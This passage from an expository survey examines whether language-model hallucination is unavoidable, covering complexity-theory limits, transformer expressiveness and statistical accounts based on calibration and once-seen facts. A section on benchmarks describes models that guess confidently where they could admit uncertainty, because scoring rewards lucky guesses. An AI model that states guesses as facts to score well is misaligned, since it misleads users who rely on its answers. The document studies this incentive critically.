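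Even a genuine oracle would not remove the limit, because machines with an oracle have a halting problem of their own, as Banerjee and colleagues point out. An oracle for ordinary programs can determine whether those programs halt, but it cannot determine, in general, whether programs that use the oracle halt.

Xu and colleagues make a more modest exception for retrieval, saying that Theorem 3 is "inapplicable" to models with databases or other tools because these provide information about the ground truth beyond the training examples. This makes sense if the database contains the right answers. But if someone fixes the model and the database first, then builds an answer key to contradict their combined answers, the pair fails just as a model alone would.

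*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* tests the more modest idea experimentally. The researchers gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, access to invented scientific facts, such as that the element "Aurorium" is a room-temperature superconductor. With retrieval, the model answered about 98.6% of 1,000 queries correctly, compared with about 81% when they trained it on the facts instead. When 15% of the data was noisy, the retrieval system scored 76.5%. Retrieval evidently helps a lot when the model lacks a fact and the retrieval store has it. But none of the questions was uncomputable, so the results are no evidence that retrieval can overcome the limits imposed by the halting problem.

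### Problems that are hard without any conjecture

Two problems in the table by Xu and colleagues are provably beyond any polynomial-time model, even if P equals NP. One is to list every string of length $n$ made from two letters. For $n = 2$ the answer is aa, ab, ba, bb. In general there are $2^n$ strings, so the complete list contains

$$n \times 2^n$$

letters. For $n = 30$, that is about 32 billion. Writing a letter takes at least one step, so a polynomial-time model runs out of time once $n$ is large enough.

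The proof is sound but has little to do with difficulty, because the task is easy and the answer is just long. A model that stops halfway fails the task, but its output contains nothing false unless it describes the list as complete. The bound also can't explain the failures that Xu and colleagues observed at $n = 7$, where the full answer is only 896 letters long.

Presburger arithmetic is a more interesting case, because its questions need only a yes or a no. It consists of statements about the whole numbers from 0 upwards that use addition, order, logical words such as "and" and "not", and the phrases "for every number" and "there is a number". It has no general multiplication. One such statement is that every number is even or odd:

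$$\forall x\, \exists y\, (x = y + y \ \text{ or } \ x = y + y + 1).$$

One statement in Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole-number addition, is that any postage from 8 pence upwards can be made from 3p and 5p stamps. Presburger arithmetic is decidable, unlike the halting problem. Imamura uses it as an example of a subject in which an algorithm can, in principle, answer every question correctly, but he adds that this implies nothing about whether a real language model will.

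The difficulty is time. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any algorithm for Presburger arithmetic needs at least about

$$2^{2^{cn}}$$

steps on some statements of length $n$, where $c$ is a positive constant. If $c$ were 0.1, the bound would be only 4 steps at length 10 but about $10^{308}$ at length 100. (The value 0.1 is just for illustration.)

The proof works because a short Presburger statement can describe an enormously long computation. A fast way to decide such statements would let a program predict the outcome of computations far longer than its own, and diagonalisation shows this is impossible. A SAT formula can describe only computations of roughly its own size, so the same proof doesn't work for SAT.

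Presburger arithmetic can therefore replace SAT in the five-step argument from P ≠ NP. A polynomial-time model that always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many Presburger statements. This is a theorem, and it holds even if the model may take $2^n$ steps. P ≠ NP is needed only to extend the claim to problems such as SAT and subset sum, whose yes answers have short certificates. That extension matters in practice because many scheduling and planning problems are of this kind, whereas few people ask chatbots to decide long Presburger statements.

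### What each argument assumes

| Argument | What it assumes about the model | Unproved conjecture? |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal argument, Theorems 1 and 2 | It is on a list that a program can produce, and it always answers. | None |
| Diagonal argument, Theorem 3 | It is computable, always answers, and learns only from examples. | None |
| Halting problem | It is computable, and declining to answer counts as an error. | None |
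| Unpredictable output (Banerjee and colleagues) | It can simulate any program and has no limit on its output. | None, but falsehood does not follow |
| Listing all strings | It runs in polynomial time and must give the complete list. | None |
| Presburger arithmetic | It runs in polynomial or exponential time and always answers yes or no. | None |
| SAT | It runs in polynomial time and always answers yes or no. | P ≠ NP |

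## The opposing view that hallucination comes from missing facts and rewarded guessing

DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, an error that no theorem about SAT or the halting problem explains. On the statistical account, pretraining teaches a model to write about birthdays roughly as often as people do, including the birthdays of people its training text never mentioned, so it has to make some dates up. Developers then test the finished model in ways that reward a lucky guess and give nothing for "I don't know".

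### Facts that appear only once

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala set out an early version of this argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). It concerns arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday, which a model can learn only by seeing them stated. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts these with systematic facts, which follow from underlying rules. The answer to the dinner puzzle is systematic, so the argument doesn't apply to SAT.

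The argument depends on an estimate of how often facts missing from the training text will come up. Alan Turing devised a method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, that divides the number of statements occurring exactly once in a sample by the size of the sample. A statement picked at random from the training text is missing from the rest of the text only if it occurs exactly once. The share of such statements therefore approximates the chance that the next statement will be new. If 20 out of 100 birthday notices concern people who appear only once, about a fifth of future notices should concern people who have not appeared at all.

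A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives to texts match how often those texts occur. If a fifth of birthday notices are new to the model, a calibrated model gives about a fifth of its probability to new notices. Because it cannot distinguish true new notices from false ones, and each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, nearly all of that fifth goes to false notices.

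Unlike the argument from P ≠ NP, this one gives an error rate. *Innovation* (2026) concludes separately that a calibrated model must hallucinate and that its hallucination rate is roughly the probability of meeting an unseen fact. The approximation holds only if false statements vastly outnumber true ones. Without further assumptions, it becomes less accurate as the training text grows relative to the number of unseen plausible statements.

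Kalai and Vempala also showed that nobody can prove a much higher minimum rate. They described a calibrated algorithm that memorises the facts in its training data and mixes them with random unseen statements. It hallucinates at close to the rate of once-seen facts. They conceded that the algorithm is neither efficient nor a good language model, but its existence is enough to rule out a much higher minimum.

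Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). In their simulations, changing the share of once-seen facts changed the amount of hallucination in the predicted direction. The size of the effect varied widely with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so they drew only qualitative conclusions. They also reduced hallucination by making models miscalibrated, so that more probability went to facts the models had learned well. This supports the claim that calibration is part of the cause.

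### Writing text and judging it

Kalai and colleagues generalised the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a version of which *Nature* published in 2026. They argue that writing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. They divide all plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. They define a hallucination as a text in $E$ that contains a plausible falsehood, which is close to the everyday meaning of the word.

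They compare writing with a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly from $E$. The task is to say which is which. Any language model can take this test if one counts a text as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. For every base model,

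$$\text{err} \ge 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that a text written by the model is an error.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the probability that the model misjudges an item in the Is-It-Valid test.
- $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors.
- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts and the share of the training distribution that those texts make up.

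The proof treats the two ways of failing the test separately. An error that the model accepts comes up in the test with probability $1/(2|E|)$, but the model writes it with probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as often.

Now suppose the model rejects valid texts that make up a share $b$ of the training distribution. These account for $b/2$ of the test. Because of calibration, the model must give rejected texts a total probability of at least $b - \delta$. At most $|V|/|E|$ of this can fall on valid texts, since there are at most $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest, at least $b - \delta - |V|/|E|$, falls on errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

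Suppose one person's birthday is missing from the training text, and a model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. That is wrong for the true date and right for all the others, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. The model accepts no dates, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or about 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.73%.

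### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The bound would mean little if $\delta$ were large. Pretraining adjusts a model to minimise its cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over the training text, where $\hat p(x)$ is the probability the model gives to text $x$. The loss falls when the model gives more probability to texts that occur in the training data.

Suppose the texts above the threshold make up 60% of the training distribution but get only 50% of the model's probability, so $\delta$ is 0.1. One could lower the loss by multiplying the probabilities of all those texts by a factor $s$ slightly above 1 and shrinking the rest to keep the total at 1. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ is exactly the size of the available improvement, in the sense that

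$$\delta = \left|\frac{d\,\text{loss}}{ds}\right| \quad\text{at } s = 1.$$

If $\delta$ is not zero, a very crude adjustment would still improve the model, so pretraining has not reached a minimum. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment should therefore finish pretraining with a small $\delta$. Kalai and colleagues support this with OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the pretrained model was well calibrated. Reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred outputs, made the calibration worse. Those measurements compare confidence with accuracy over four options, so they are only indirect evidence about $\delta$ for free text.

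A model can avoid the bound by being badly calibrated. If it always replies "I don't know", it never states a falsehood. But if people in the training text answer 90% of such questions, the model imitates that text poorly. Its $\delta$ is 0.9, and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls to zero. The theorem therefore constrains models that imitate their training text well.

### The birthday calculation

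For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues replace the Is-It-Valid error with something one can count. They suppose that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, and that "I don't know" is also acceptable. A singleton is a question that the training data answers exactly once. The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the number of singletons divided by the number $N$ of training examples. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

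$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. The 2 is there because each question has two acceptable responses, the right answer and "I don't know".

Suppose a model trains on 100 million examples about birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people who appear only once. The singleton rate is 0.20, each question has 364 wrong answers, and $N$ is $10^8$. This gives

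$$0.20 - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln 10^8}{10^4} - \delta \approx 0.200 - 0.0055 - 0.0146 - \delta \approx 0.18 - \delta.$$

If $\delta$ is close to zero, at least about 18% of the model's responses to such questions are false. The same theorem provides an efficient and perfectly calibrated training method whose error rate is at most about 20.1% with these numbers, so the 18% lower bound is close to the best possible. The bound requires a lot of data, because with 10,000 examples the term containing $N$ would be about 0.90 and the bound would guarantee nothing.

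The model may have memorised the birthdays of people it has seen once (the singletons), so it need not be wrong about them. The expected errors are about people it has never seen, and the singletons are used only to estimate how often such people come up.

The theorem covers any training algorithm, however long it runs. The training data contains no information about the birthdays missing from it, so we can treat those dates as drawn at random after training ends, and no amount of computation could predict them. Real facts are seldom this random. For instance, a model might guess somebody's native language from their name, and the theorem would then overstate its errors.

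Besides missing facts, Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors to models that cannot represent a simple pattern. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s, predicts each word from only the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He" both end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for both and cannot correctly choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time.

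They explain the miscounted Ds in DEEPSEEK similarly. The model receives the word as tokens such as D/EEP/SEE/K, not as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out in its chain of thought and counts correctly.

Kalai and colleagues list computational hardness as one of several additional factors in hallucination, alongside unfamiliar prompts and errors copied from the training text. They accept that complexity theory limits every AI system, and they cite Xu and colleagues for errors on hard problems, but they disagree about how much hallucination this explains.

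### Tests that reward a guess

Post-training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance, and it does reduce some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Kalai and colleagues argue that confident guessing survives because most benchmarks that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. Guessing a birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always at least slightly better.

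Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA for science questions and SWE-bench for software repairs. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer containing a hallucination. If two models have the same knowledge, but one admits uncertainty and the other always guesses, the guesser will rank higher on nearly all of these tests. Adding a few special tests for hallucination would not change that, so Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks award points.

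Their proposal is to state a confidence target $t$ in each question's instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If a model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. The table shows what this means for an answer that is 80% likely to be right:

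| Confidence target $t$ | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score at 80% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | "I don't know" |

(The 2025 version of the paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would correspond to a target of two-thirds.)

Some exams, including India's JEE and GATE, already penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state a confidence target, because test-takers cannot otherwise know how cautious to be. One model could then perform best at every target by answering whenever its confidence exceeds that target.

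The reasoning about scores is sound, and anyone can check the scoring rules. But the rules alone don't show how much of the hallucination in deployed models they cause. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different rules. The incentive to guess also arises only when a model is uncertain, and that uncertainty has some other source.

### "Inevitable only for base models"

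Kalai and colleagues reject the general claim that hallucination is unavoidable, which they attribute to Xu and colleagues, among others. They write that "hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". Their counterexample is a system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator to answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it is of little use for conversation.

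The quoted phrase is a little stronger than the theorem, which also allows a base model to avoid errors by being badly calibrated. In a post on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues say hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. They add that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some real questions have no answer that anyone could find. A model could therefore fall short of perfect accuracy without hallucinating.

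The counterexample refutes any claim that computational limits alone force every possible system to state falsehoods, but not the argument from P ≠ NP, which assumes that the model must always say yes or no. Search is a less complete remedy than abstention, because when a search finds nothing, the model still scores better on most benchmarks if it guesses.

### Limited memory

Abstaining reliably requires a model to recognise which facts it has learned. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, argue that this is difficult when memory is limited. They assume perfect training data that contains every true fact, so the model may treat any statement it has not seen as false. Hallucination remains even though no facts are missing from the data.

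A spell-checker that stores a short code for each word, instead of the word itself, has the same difficulty. It accepts every word on its list, but also the occasional misspelling that shares a code with a real word. Longer codes make these errors rarer but take up more space.

Guo and Li suppose that a model gives each statement a confidence between 0 and 1 and loses points according to the logarithm of its error, as in pretraining. They prove that, when true statements are very rare among plausible ones, the best use of limited memory is to give all true statements the same high confidence. Most false statements get zero, but a fraction $q$ of them get the same high confidence as the true ones. The memory needed for each fact is

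$$\log_2 \frac{1}{q} \text{ bits}.$$

With 20 bits per fact, $q$ is about one in a million, but there are ten trillion possible 13-digit identity numbers. If 10,000 of them were real, the model would accept about 9.5 million false ones. These would have the same scores as the real numbers, so no confidence threshold could reject them without rejecting the real ones too.

Guo and Li trained small transformers, the largest with about 33,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As predicted, the models gave some false strings the same high confidence as the true ones. Separating true from false strings as well as these models did took about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum. Guo and Li then adapted Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with about two billion parameters, to recognise either 10,000 random identity numbers or 10,000 real book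 numbers. Here the information needed was 14–22% above the minimum, and the regularities of real book numbers made no measurable difference.

These experiments asked models to judge statements rather than write them, and the facts followed no pattern the models could exploit. Still, they show that training a model to abstain is harder than it sounds. According to Guo and Li, stricter filtering reduces hallucinations only by making the model refuse questions it could have answered correctly. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires more memory, and they explain that retrieval helps because the facts can be stored outside the model.

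### Generalising beyond the examples

Other results concern models that try to go beyond their training data. Suppose a model has seen the numbers 4, 8 and 16 and must produce more of the same kind. Writing 12 is right if the rule is "multiples of four" but wrong if it is "powers of two". The model can avoid this error by writing only powers of two, but if the rule is "multiples of four", it will leave out most of the valid numbers.

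Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) studied this trade-off for languages, which in this theory are sets of valid texts. As Kalai and colleagues summarise it, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid texts or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Because the training examples fit more than one language, even a model that could solve every SAT formula instantly could not determine from them which language is the right one.

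### What unlimited computing power would change

None of these main results assumes P ≠ NP, so they would all hold even if P equalled NP. The birthday theorem applies to any algorithm, and Guo and Li limit a model's storage, not its running time, so extra computing time would not help in either case. The results on generalisation also set no time limit. The exception in the work of Kalai and colleagues is their example of encrypted messages, which a model with unlimited time could decipher by trying every key.

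A model with unlimited computing power could be certain of the answer for any logical formula, so it would gain nothing by guessing, but it would still have an incentive to guess a stranger's birthday. With today's limits, a model may be just as unsure about a long formula as about the birthday, and a benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards a guess in both cases.

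## How much computation a language model performs, and which assumption that requires

The argument from P ≠ NP applies to models that answer in polynomial time. A model runs once for every token it writes, so its running time is limited only if the length of its reply is limited. Xu and colleagues state that all existing language models answer in polynomial time, which is true only if something sets that limit.

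### The claim that attention sets a ceiling

Sikka and Sikka derive a limit on what language models can do from the design of the transformer. In each layer, a step called attention compares the tokens with one another. If a prompt has $N$ tokens and the model represents each one as a list of $d$ numbers, attention takes about $N^2 \cdot d$ operations. They treat this as the number of operations in the whole computation, and argue that a model cannot carry out any task that needs more.

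According to the theorem, a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response" if its prompt has $N$ tokens and contains a task of complexity $O(n^3)$ or higher, where $n < N$.

The proof cites the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Let $\mathrm{TIME}(t(n))$ be the class of decision problems that a Turing machine can solve in at most a constant multiple of $t(n)$ steps. In its usual modern form, the theorem is

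$$\mathrm{TIME}(t_1(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{TIME}(t_2(n)) \quad\text{if}\quad \frac{t_1(n)\log t_1(n)}{t_2(n)} \to 0.$$

The symbol ⊊ means that the larger class contains everything in the smaller one and more. The result requires that a machine can compute the limit $t_2(n)$ within about $t_2(n)$ steps, which is true of familiar functions such as $n^3$ and $2^n$. A machine can therefore solve some problems in cubic time that no machine can solve in quadratic time.

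This needs no unproved conjecture, but it guarantees only that such problems exist. Showing that a particular task is one of them takes a separate proof, and some of the paper's examples do not belong to this group. For example, multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ tables of numbers takes about $n^3$ steps by the schoolbook method. The prompt has to contain both tables, which have $2n^2$ entries in total, so $N^2$ is at least $4n^4$, which is more than $n^3$. A task can thus meet the conditions of the theorem and still need less computation than one pass through the model.

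Sikka and Sikka also claim that a model cannot give the number of strings of length $k$ that can be formed from $n$ tokens, because listing them would take $n^k$ steps. But a program can compute this number, $n^k$, without listing the strings. For two tokens and a length of 30, it can start from 2 and double 29 times to get 1,073,741,824.

The paper supports its estimate of the computation with a measurement. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a prompt of 17 tokens. The model has about 3.2 billion parameters, so one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token comes to 2 × 3.2 billion × 17, or about 109 billion operations. The measurement therefore seems to cover a single pass over the prompt, which produces only the first token of a reply.

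### A longer reply buys more computation

On the programming forum Lobsters, the user hwayne's main objection to Sikka and Sikka was that they confuse the computation needed to predict the next token with the computation needed to produce the whole output. A processor also does a fixed amount of work per clock cycle, but it can sort a long list by running for more cycles.

The objection is correct. Suppose the model writes $T$ tokens after a prompt of $N$. Software usually stores the intermediate results for earlier tokens, so the model only has to compare each new token with the ones before it. Attention then takes about

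$$(N+T)^2 \cdot d$$

operations in total. With a prompt of 100 tokens and a chain of thought of 10,000, $(N+T)^2$ is about 100 million. A task that takes $N^3$ steps needs only a million.

Sikka and Sikka say that "intuitively" they do not expect models that write a long chain of thought to escape the limit, though they leave a rigorous analysis to later work. Their first reason is that the basic operation still takes the same amount of computation, which may be too little for the step it has to perform. This reason is weak, because an algorithm can break a large computation into very small steps. Their second reason is that developers allow far fewer tokens than many complex tasks would need. This is often true, but it makes the limit depend on how much computation someone pays for.

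A version of their theorem does hold for models with a fixed cap on output. If a developer stops every reply at 10,000 tokens, however long the prompt is, the total work grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length, and by the time hierarchy theorem there are problems that such a model must get wrong. Financial Express' *The ceiling problem* retells the argument in this form, assuming a finite amount of computation for each response. The article adds that a model cannot recognise when a task exceeds its capacity, but the time hierarchy theorem doesn't imply this, since a program can count its own steps and report that it has reached its limit.

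The Lobsters commenter also objected to the claim that checking an answer takes at least as long as finding it. Multiplying tables is again a good counterexample. Rūsiņš Freivalds's method checks whether $AB = C$ by picking a random column $r$ of zeros and ones and comparing $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. This takes about $3n^2$ multiplications instead of $n^3$. A wrong $C$ passes at most half the time, so its chance of passing 20 independent checks is less than one in a million. Sikka and Sikka's claim is better supported for proving that a route is the shortest, because nobody knows a fast way to check that in general.

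### What one pass can compute

Theorists have worked out fairly precisely what transformers can do with and without a chain of thought. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results that compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority" (a majority gate outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1). Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, a longer prompt makes the corresponding circuit wider but not deeper.

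If the numbers inside the model have about $\log n$ bits of precision for a prompt of $n$ tokens, a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. Such circuits can do many steps at once, which is enough to multiply long numbers, but they probably cannot do long computations in which each step depends on the one before.

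Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, give the example of deciding whether a network of one-way links contains a path between two points, such as a sequence of one-way flights from Oslo to Lima. A transformer that answers immediately cannot solve this problem for networks of every size, unless TC⁰ is much more powerful than theorists believe. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, so this limit depends on a conjecture.

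By the same reasoning, a model that has to answer yes or no to a SAT problem with its first token must make errors if NP is larger than TC⁰. This assumption is safer than P ≠ NP, which implies it, but it is also unproved.

### What a chain of thought adds

The power of a transformer depends on how many tokens it writes before answering, as a function of the length $n$ of the prompt:

| Tokens before the answer | What an idealised transformer can compute |
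|---|---|
| None, or about $\log n$ | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to $n$ | Everything a machine can do in about $n$ steps, and nothing that takes much more than $n^2$ |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything that any computer can compute |

The two middle rows come from a result of Merrill and Sabharwal. They write $\mathrm{CoT}(t(n))$ for the class of problems that some transformer can solve after writing $t(n)$ tokens, and prove that

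$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2),$$

where the tilde means that logarithmic factors do not count. If $t(n)$ is a polynomial, the bounds on both sides are polynomial too.

In the proof that a transformer can do everything a Turing machine can, each token records one step of the machine. A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The transformer has no tape, so it works out the current symbol from the earlier tokens. It adds up the head's moves to find the head's current position, finds the last earlier step at which the head was there, and reads the symbol the machine wrote at that step.

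Suppose the machine writes X on square 0 and moves right, then writes Y on square 1 and moves left. The moves add up to zero, so the head is back on square 0. It last visited that square at step 1, when it wrote X, so the current symbol is X.

Attention computes averages instead of sums, which complicates the matching. Position 3 comes out as 3/10 after ten steps but as 3/20 after twenty. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore pair 3/10 with 1/10 and 3/20 with 1/20. As vectors, the two pairs point in the same direction, so they become identical when the transformer rescales them to a standard length.

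The construction shows that suitable parameters exist, but does not show that training would find them. It also requires an idealised form of attention and a small change to the way most transformers rescale their numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model polynomially many times is probably impractical. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) reports that longer reasoning was associated with lower success rates for most models and types of task. But models may reason for longer on harder tasks, so this correlation does not show that the extra tokens are useless.

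Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 for transformers whose numerical precision stays fixed as the prompt grows. According to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), a chain of thought lets a model with few layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally many layers.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved what amounts to a corrected version of the Sikkas' theorem. For any reasonable allowance of $r(n) \ge n$ tokens and any $\varepsilon > 0$,

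$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}).$$

For any fixed limit on the number of tokens a transformer can write, there are problems it cannot solve, even if P equals NP. A slightly higher limit is enough to solve some of them. For example, transformers that write about $n^{1.01}$ tokens can solve some problem that no transformer can solve with about $n$ tokens.

Le and colleagues start by simulating transformers on Turing machines and Turing machines on transformers. Combined with the time hierarchy theorem, these simulations show that transformers can solve more problems with $r(n)^9$ tokens than with $r(n)$. To narrow this large gap, they suppose that going from $r(n)$ to $r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}$ tokens lets transformers solve no new problems. They then pad inputs with filler symbols, which makes the same number of tokens a smaller power of the input's length, and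 deduce that going on to $r(n)^{1+2\varepsilon}$ tokens doesn't help either. Repeating the argument eventually implies that $r(n)^9$ tokens don't help, which contradicts the first result, so the supposition is false.

### Combining two facts

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, connect hallucination with a computationally trivial task. For example, a user provides a family tree and asks for somebody's grandparent, or lists each person's mother and each mother's profession and asks what John's mother does for a living. An ordinary program can answer either question with two lookups, so NP-hardness is not involved. A wrong answer contradicts the prompt, which makes it an intrinsic hallucination in the terms of Kalai and colleagues.

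The theorem is about one layer of a transformer. The layer has $H$ attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention operation, and each head outputs $d$ numbers with $p$ bits of precision. If each list has $n$ entries and

$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n,$$

the layer cannot answer every such question correctly.

In the proof, Grace knows everyone's mother, Faye knows every mother's profession, and Xavier has to name the profession of John's mother. Grace can tell Xavier that John's mother is Helen. Faye has not heard Grace, so she doesn't know which profession he needs and has to send all $n$, which takes about $n \log_2 n$ bits. If she sends fewer, two different lists of professions produce the same message, and Xavier cannot tell which is right.

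An attention layer is in the same position as Xavier. At the word "John", each head computes a weighted average over the whole prompt. The list of professions contributes only $d$ numbers to the numerator of that average and one to the denominator. With $H$ heads and $p$ bits per number, that gives $H(d+1)p$ bits.

A layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can receive 66,048 bits in this way. A list of 10,000 professions needs about 132,900 bits. The theorem then guarantees an error rate of at least about 17% over random lists and questions. It allows Faye, Grace and Xavier unlimited computing power, so it relies on no unproven conjecture and would hold even if P equalled NP.

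Real models have dozens of layers, so one layer could identify John's mother and a later one could find her profession. A model can also write "John's mother is Helen" and then look up Helen. Peng and colleagues accept that a short chain of thought could plausibly solve this two-step problem, but they prove that a single-layer model needs far more tokens for a long sequence of such steps. For models with many layers, they assume a conjecture about memory that is similar to P ≠ NP.

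Chen, Peng and Wu later removed the need for a conjecture. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, they proved that a transformer with $L$ layers needs a width that grows polynomially with the length of the prompt to combine $L$ functions in sequence. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the single-layer result to state-space models, an alternative to transformers. These results explain why a model might fail to combine many facts without writing out intermediate steps, but they are not evidence that current models cannot combine two.

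### Which conjecture fits which model

The argument from P ≠ NP assumes one fixed program whose answer depends only on the prompt. Other descriptions of a language model require other assumptions if we want to conclude that it makes errors on SAT:

| How the model answers | Assumption needed |
|---|---|
| With its first token, always choosing the likeliest | NP is larger than TC⁰ |
| After polynomially many tokens, always choosing the likeliest | P ≠ NP |
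| After polynomially many tokens, drawn at random | NP is not contained in BPP |
| With a different polynomial-size network for each input length | NP is not contained in P/poly |

Each assumption implies the ones above it, so the table runs from the safest to the most demanding.

BPP is the class of decision problems that some randomised polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly with a probability of at least 2/3 on every input. Any fixed probability above 1/2 would define the same class, because repeating the algorithm and taking the majority answer makes errors rarer. If each run is correct with a probability of 2/3, the majority of 101 runs is wrong less than once in a thousand times.

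A threshold barely above 1/2 would make the definition too broad. A program could try one random assignment and answer yes if it satisfies the formula. Otherwise, it could toss a coin weighted very slightly towards no. With a suitable weighting, the program is right more than half the time on every formula, but with 100 variables the margin can be as small as about one in $10^{30}$.

If NP is not contained in BPP, a model that draws its tokens at random has less than a 2/3 chance of answering correctly on each of infinitely many formulas, though it may still sometimes get each one right. Most theorists believe that BPP equals P, in which case this assumption is no stronger than P ≠ NP.

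Randomness often makes no difference. As Kolaitis and Sengupta point out, each pass through a transformer is deterministic, and only the choice of the next token is random. If the answer is the first token, software can choose whichever of "yes" and "no" is more probable. After a chain of thought this is no longer practical, because the probability of "yes" is a sum over an enormous number of possible chains. But computers usually generate random numbers with a deterministic program. If its starting value is fixed, the whole reply is deterministic, and assuming P ≠ NP is again enough.

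The last row of the table describes a developer who builds a new network whenever the inputs get longer. P/poly is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length and no requirement that a single method produce them all. Li and colleagues use a model of this kind, in which a chain of $T$ tokens can evaluate any circuit with $T$ gates if the transformer's parameters may differ for each input length.

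This freedom lets P/poly include uncomputable problems. For example, if all computer programs are numbered, a string of $n$ ones can stand for the question of whether program $n$ ever stops. One stored bit for each length is enough to answer correctly, although no algorithm can compute all the bits. P ≠ NP limits only single algorithms that handle every input length, so as far as anyone knows, it could be true even if every problem in NP has small circuits.

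Theorists doubt that NP is contained in P/poly because of a theorem Richard Karp and Richard Lipton published in 1980, which shows that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level. The hierarchy consists of questions with a fixed number of alternations between "there is" and "for every". SAT uses only "there is", since the question is whether there is an assignment that works. The dinner host would use both to ask whether, for every set of cancellations, there is a guest list that still satisfies the rules.

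If small circuits could solve SAT, they could also find guest lists by settling one guest at a time. The host could then replace the question "for every set of cancellations, is there a working guest list?" with "is there a small circuit that produces a working guest list for every set of cancellations?" The answer would be the same, but "there is" would now come before "for every". Repeating this swap would reduce any fixed number of alternations to two. Most theorists think that extra alternations make problems harder, so they expect NP not to be contained in P/poly, but nobody has proved this.

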